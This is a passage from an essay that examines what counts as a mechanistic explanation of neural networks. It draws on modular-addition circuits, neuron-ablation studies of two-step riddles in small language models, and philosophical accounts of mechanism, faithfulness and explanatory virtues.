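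Some facts about training remain unexplained. Networks with a single hidden layer that receive numbers as bare symbols tend to use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. If researchers add another layer, or let the network learn its own representation of the numbers, it uses only a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this effect but do not know why it happens.

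We can explain how a trained network adds without answering such questions. If someone typed the same weights into a computer by hand, the copy would add in the same way, and the same description would explain how, even though the copy had never been trained. In Salmon's terms, the training belongs to an etiological explanation of the network, and the angles and phases belong to a constitutive explanation of what it does. Likewise, biologists could explain how the feedforward loop delays a gene without settling why the loop evolved.

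A network's history can suggest which of its parts still contribute and which are leftovers, but only examining the trained network can confirm or refute this. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the extra circles in the Pizza network had formed early to compensate for the algorithm's weakness, and that weight decay had later made them largely irrelevant. But when Yip and colleagues analysed similar networks after training, they found that responses of this kind still helped with the difficult pairs.

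Training does become part of the answer when the question is about networks in general. Describing one circuit cannot explain why networks trained on this task add using angles, because that depends on what training tends to produce. Simon and colleagues compare a theory of training to physics and the study of trained networks' mechanisms to biology, and expect each to help the other. The experiments by Sager and colleagues involve both. One network still works after losing many units because its computation is spread evenly over its units, and it is spread evenly because the learning rule gave every unit an equally strong signal.

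## Neurons that change a language model's answer: from causal effect to mechanism

The researchers who studied modular addition knew exactly what function their networks computed, so they could more easily recognise its steps inside the networks. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model's answers, so researchers often remove parts of the model and see which answers change. In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published an example using Qwen3-32B, which answers a riddle about The Lion King with "Scar", the lion who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that removing these neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.24, compared with 0.91 when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

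These neurons are hidden units in the model's MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. Many researchers had stopped treating single neurons as units of explanation because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

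The riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to the lion who killed his father. The answer "Simba" suggests that the model stopped after the first step, but it doesn't show that the 18 neurons carry out the second. Yavuz found that when smaller models get such questions wrong without any interference, they typically give the halfway answer too, for example "Denmark" for the capital of the country where Hamlet is set. A model may therefore output "Simba" whenever something disturbs the second step. Goodfire's comparison with random neurons shows that this group affects the answer, but not what the group does.

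### Testing every subset

Goodfire's public account also leaves out why the group had 18 members and whether a smaller group would have been enough. Yavuz studied these questions in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, using groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each. The groups were new, so the results do not directly confirm or refute Goodfire's.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Yavuz measured the margin between the correct token *c* and an alternative *w*:

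m = logit(c) − logit(w)

A margin of 4 means that the model considers the correct token about 55 times as probable as the alternative, since e⁴ ≈ 55. If m₀ is the normal margin and m(S) the margin after an intervention on a set of neurons S, the effect of the intervention is

Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S)

The answer flips when Δ(S) is greater than m₀, because the model then prefers the alternative.

The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 lowered it by 24%. The effect vanished when Yavuz instead replaced their activations with the ones they had on other capital questions. These activations were almost the same for every question, typically differing by about 0.12, compared with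 a usual size of about 2.53. By ordinary standards, the zeroing results alone would have been enough to conclude that the model uses these neurons to answer questions about capitals.

These neurons therefore can't supply the information that a particular answer is Paris. They resemble the heart of a person completing words, which has to beat but doesn't beat differently for different words. In Craver's terms, they pass the bottom-up test, since changing them changes the behaviour, but they seem to fail the top-down test, since changing the question barely changes them. The 27% effect is real, but it comes from comparing the neurons' usual activity with silence, and they never fell silent on these questions. They may still contribute to something all the questions have in common, such as choosing between two lettered options, but this experiment could not reveal that.

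For the second experiment, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and kept those that each model could answer. Yavuz then recorded the neurons' activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied them into the model as it processed the full question. If a neuron's activation depends on which step the model has reached, this should push the answer back towards Simba, the answer to the first step.

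| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions studied | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons, over all flipped questions | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two sufficient sets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
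| Effect on the group's own question, as a multiple of m₀ | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on other questions, as a multiple of m₀ | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Unlike the neurons in the first experiment, these respond to the content of the question. Copying the activations raised the logit of the halfway answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. Zeroing a similar group mainly lowered the logit of the correct answer. When asked for the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B then answered "France", which is neither the correct answer nor the halfway one. But copying activations from a different two-step question also removed most of the margin, so part of the effect is disruption. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the halfway answer.

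The smallest sets show that a group can contain far more neurons than it takes to change an answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer, but the model may use more than four to get from Simba to Scar. The rest of the network was still running, and nobody showed that those four could produce the answer by themselves. By contrast, each of the rival circuits for XOR could compute the function alone.

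The same distinction affects how to read the sets that share no neurons. Additive effects alone can produce such sets, even if none is a backup for another. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If m₀ is 2, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 form three separate sets that each flip it. If m₀ is 5, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine must share at least six neurons. The two cases differ only in how confident the model is. Yavuz's results fit this picture fairly well. Effects within the groups were close to additive, and separate sets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split shouldn't be given much weight.

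The weak transfer to other questions is harder to interpret. Rephrasing a question barely changed which subsets had the largest effects, but a group selected for The Lion King had little effect on the answer to a question about Kenya. If the phenomenon to be explained is the answer "Scar", this is no problem, because neurons related to lions needn't affect questions about Kenya. If it is the model's ability to combine two facts, we should expect some part of the mechanism to work on both questions, and these groups don't seem to be that part. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps of questions that go from a city to its state to the state's capital. Sets like these would explain more than one answer, at least for questions about American cities.

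### Effect, role and organisation

Hu and colleagues divide the inference from such experiments to a mechanism into five steps, each of which answers a separate question:

1. Are neurons the right parts, or should we look at combinations of neurons, circuits or patterns over time?
2. Does the network use the information we can read from those parts?
3. What does each part do?
4. How do the parts' roles depend on one another?
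5. Which of these findings stay the same in other conditions or other networks?

All five steps depend on how researchers take their measurements, as the contrast between zeroing neurons and copying in other values showed. Researchers needn't follow this order, and what they learn in the fifth step may lead them back to the first. For example, circuits in language models can keep roughly the same algorithm during training while the components that carry it out change.

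The second step is necessary because information can be present in a system without affecting what it does. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Removing or replacing a neuron's activation is a better test of whether the model uses the information than reading the activation is. Goodfire and Yavuz both removed or replaced activations, so their evidence reaches the second step.

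At the third step, a large effect can be misleading. When experimenters suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region it recovers. The sudden loss seems to disturb other circuits, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes. In a language model, the effect of removing an attention head can instead understate what the head contributes, because later components may partly make up for the loss within the same run. How much they do so varies with the text.

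To find out what the Lion King neurons do, we would need a hypothesis that could fail. Perhaps they retrieve who killed Simba's father. Removing them should then also make the model answer the direct question, "Who killed Simba's father?", incorrectly. Or perhaps they stop the model from giving the intermediate answer, in which case it might still answer the direct question correctly without them but would get other two-step questions about the film wrong. Both hypotheses predict that removing the neurons changes the answer to the original riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", so repeating the original experiment with better controls won't decide between them.

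Yavuz's data provide little evidence about the fourth step. Few pairs of neurons had a joint effect that differed much from the sum of their separate effects (4 of 726 pairs in Qwen3-1.7B). This shows how their effects combine in the final margin, but not how the neurons are connected, because two neurons can have additive effects whether they work side by side or one partly drives the other. Yavuz therefore does not claim to have recovered the connections of a circuit. For a mechanist this is a large omission, because a mechanism differs from a collection of relevant parts in being organised.

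### Competing definitions

Researchers disagree about what a mechanism is, which makes it harder to say when they have found one. Their ideas about what to look for range from a simple diagram of how components connect to a full causal account. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues still saw no general logic for getting from interpretability results to formal claims about mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

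The simplest is to identify a mechanism with a circuit and a circuit with a subgraph, meaning some of the network's components and the connections between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, set out three common tests for a circuit C in a model M. It should behave like the model, which is called faithfulness. It should also be complete and minimal. Let F measure performance and let C \ K mean C without the parts in K. Completeness requires that, for every set K of parts in the circuit,

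|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small

Minimality requires that, for every part *v* in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

These tests account for backup parts better than removing one part at a time does. Suppose our circuit for regulating the blood omits the right kidney. If we removed the left one, the circuit would fail but the body would still regulate its blood, so the circuit is incomplete. If the circuit includes both kidneys, the left one passes the minimality test, because removing it makes a large difference once the right one is gone. Researchers can't always satisfy all three criteria, and with large networks they usually settle for approximations.

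A subgraph can pass these tests without anyone knowing what its parts do. It shows entities and the connections between them but not the entities' activities, so by the standards of Machamer and colleagues it would be a sketch at best. People also disagree about where one circuit ends. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes starting with the idea that training selects among circuits and treating how to delineate them as a detail to settle later, but concludes that this is the main problem.

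Some philosophers have therefore applied the new mechanists' ideas to neural networks. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends dividing a network into functionally relevant components, identifying their roles, and then recombining them to see how they produce the behaviour. Iwan Williams and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers to clarify such concepts, including what it means to decompose a network. This approach supplies the missing roles and organisation, but it also inherits the mechanists' difficulties. "Functionally relevant" has to pick out the right parts of a network, as "component" had to for neurons, and relevance can't do this alone because an arbitrary part, such as a quarter of a neuron, can be relevant too.

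Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which has four features:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, and not a larger system that might also include search tools or other models.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real things in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
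- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The claim that Goodfire's 18 neurons affect the answer meets most of these conditions. It is about the model itself, neurons are real parts of the model, and the experiment could have failed. It doesn't meet the third condition, because it gives no chain of causes from the riddle to the answer. That condition is close to the productive continuity that Machamer and colleagues required of the sodium channel, so a definition that includes it is much closer to theirs than the subgraph view is.

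Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's own. They think a network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. Networks that compute XOR have many rival explanations, so it is doubtful that current tests could pick out the ideal one, even if it exists.

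Explanatory faithfulness alone favours too much detail. A list of every weight and multiplication predicts the intermediate values perfectly, but it is the network's equivalent of Franklin-Hall's atomic model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by requiring good explanations to compress what they describe into something people can understand. How much to compress depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to guarantee safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." This describes practice reasonably well, but it answers the stop problem by letting the user decide where to stop.

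### Virtues that might decide between explanations

A definition rules some descriptions out but doesn't rank those that remain. In their paper on evaluation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that two groups of researchers studied networks that perform the same algebraic task and gave seemingly valid but mutually inconsistent accounts of them. They propose comparing such accounts by their "explanatory virtues", properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider the most important to be simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary.

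An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it make it worse. Formally, it is at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. Consider the explanation "the model says 'Scar' because of these 12 neurons". If we can drop eight of them and account for the flipped answer just as well, the original explanation was easy to vary. Yavuz's search through every subset is in effect a test of this virtue, and most of the groups did badly.

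Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties several observations together:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

The numerator is the probability of all the observations together, given the explanation E, and the denominator is the product of their separate probabilities. Ten separate lists of neurons for ten questions would score zero if they implied that each answer was unrelated to the rest. An account of how a model combines any two facts would score higher, because success on one question would be evidence of success on another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits poorly on this measure because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and say little about how circuits share parts.

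It is less clear that all these virtues are signs of truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures of simplicity (the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and admit that these measures may rank explanations differently. Training is also not guaranteed to produce tidy mechanisms. They allow that a model may sometimes rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case the true explanation of its answers would be long and would unify very little. Virtues like these seem more useful for choosing which explanation to test next than for deciding which one is right.

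### One word in terms of entities and activities

None of these proposals uses the definition from 2000 unchanged, but we can try applying it to the first word of the answer to "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?"

| Element of the definition | In the language model |
|---|---|
| Set-up conditions | the trained weights, and the question as a row of tokens, each with a starting vector (a list of numbers) |
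| Entities | the vector at each position, the attention heads and the MLP neurons |
| Activities | attention heads copy information between positions; neurons fire and add to the vectors |
| Organisation | the order of the layers and the strengths of the connections |
| Termination condition | a score for every token, with "Scar" on top |

The neurons' activity is surprisingly easy to state. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the running total that passes through the layers. If *x* is that total, aᵢ the activation of neuron *i* and wᵢ its vector, an MLP layer does this:

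x → x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The model computes its scores from the final *x*. If each unit of a neuron's activation raises the score for "Scar" by 0.2 and lowers the score for "Simba" by 0.1, an activation of 3 adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the margin directly, ignoring a rescaling step. The neuron may also affect the margin indirectly, because later layers take the changed total as input.

This lets researchers say what a neuron does, which is more informative than saying what it responds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Describing the neuron by this effect presumably fits Machamer and colleagues' view that activities provide the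 explanation.

Other parts of the definition fit less well. A channel protein has a location and a shape, and much of its organisation is spatial. A neuron in a language model is a step in a calculation that different computers, or different chips in one computer, can carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks mathematical objects, yet their first paper describes ontic explanations as consisting of real, physical entities. These claims can be reconciled if the entities are parts of a running program, which exist whenever a machine carries out those steps. The order of the layers then takes the place of spatial arrangement. This seems acceptable, but it requires a broader sense of "entity" than the examples from biology did.

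A more serious problem is that the definition is too easy to satisfy. Molecular biologists had to discover the steps between a depolarisation and an open pore, so a description without gaps was an achievement. Anyone with a language model's weights can produce such a description immediately by listing the additions and multiplications. The list also bottoms out where it should, in activities that everyone finds unproblematic, yet it doesn't explain why the model outputs "Scar". Besides continuity and familiar activities, an explanation needs a division into larger steps, such as "find the main character". Those steps are described with verbs too, but the experiments are meant to establish whether the model performs them.

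What the experiments show also depends on the termination condition. Yavuz mainly measured the first token of the answer. When Qwen3-1.7B had to name the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the intervention changed its reply from "England" to "Liverpool, England". The first token now gives the intermediate answer, the city, but the full reply still names the right country. Another reply counted as flipped began "Albert Einstein was born", which could easily continue "in Germany". The intervention clearly changed the outcome if the termination condition is the next token, but it may have changed only the wording if the condition is a completed answer. The model also adds each token it produces to the text and runs again, so the end of one run becomes part of the set-up of the next, as with the channels along an axon.

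### Roles without a fixed place

Everything so far assumes that the model's work divides into roles and that parts of the model fill them. The philosophers Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013 that this assumption fails for some biological systems. They take mechanistic explanation to require decomposition (dividing what a system does into simpler operations) and localisation (assigning those operations to parts). But some neuroscientists explain what a brain does by the overall pattern of its connections, or by how its total activity changes over time, and no particular region produces either of these.

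Mechanists have two main replies. One is that Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement already allows a model of a whole system's dynamics to explain, as with the equations for the circadian clock. The other is that a component needn't be in one place, and that a role can belong to many scattered cells if together they do something we can identify.

Networks that add on a circle support the mechanists by showing that a function can be distributed over many parts and still decompose into contributions from each. The result depends on how evenly the units' phases are spread, which is a property of the whole group, yet Yip and colleagues could say what each unit contributes.

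Factual knowledge in language models may work in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have little effect on the model's prediction for any given token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (layers that use only some of their neurons for each token), the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

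A small share of a large model is still a lot of neurons, so the mechanism for one word is larger than that figure makes it sound. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it had to keep for each token grew about twentyfold. Someone could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to explain how they produce the word together.

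Silberstein and Chemero's objection would be stronger if what a part did depended so heavily on the other parts that it had no stable contribution of its own. Self-repair in language models is some evidence of such dependence, because removing one component changes what later ones do. Yavuz's results are evidence against it, since adding up the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. But Yavuz chose neurons whose individual effects were sizeable, either when measured or according to a rough calculation. This method is likely to miss neurons that matter only in combination, which are the ones the objection is about.
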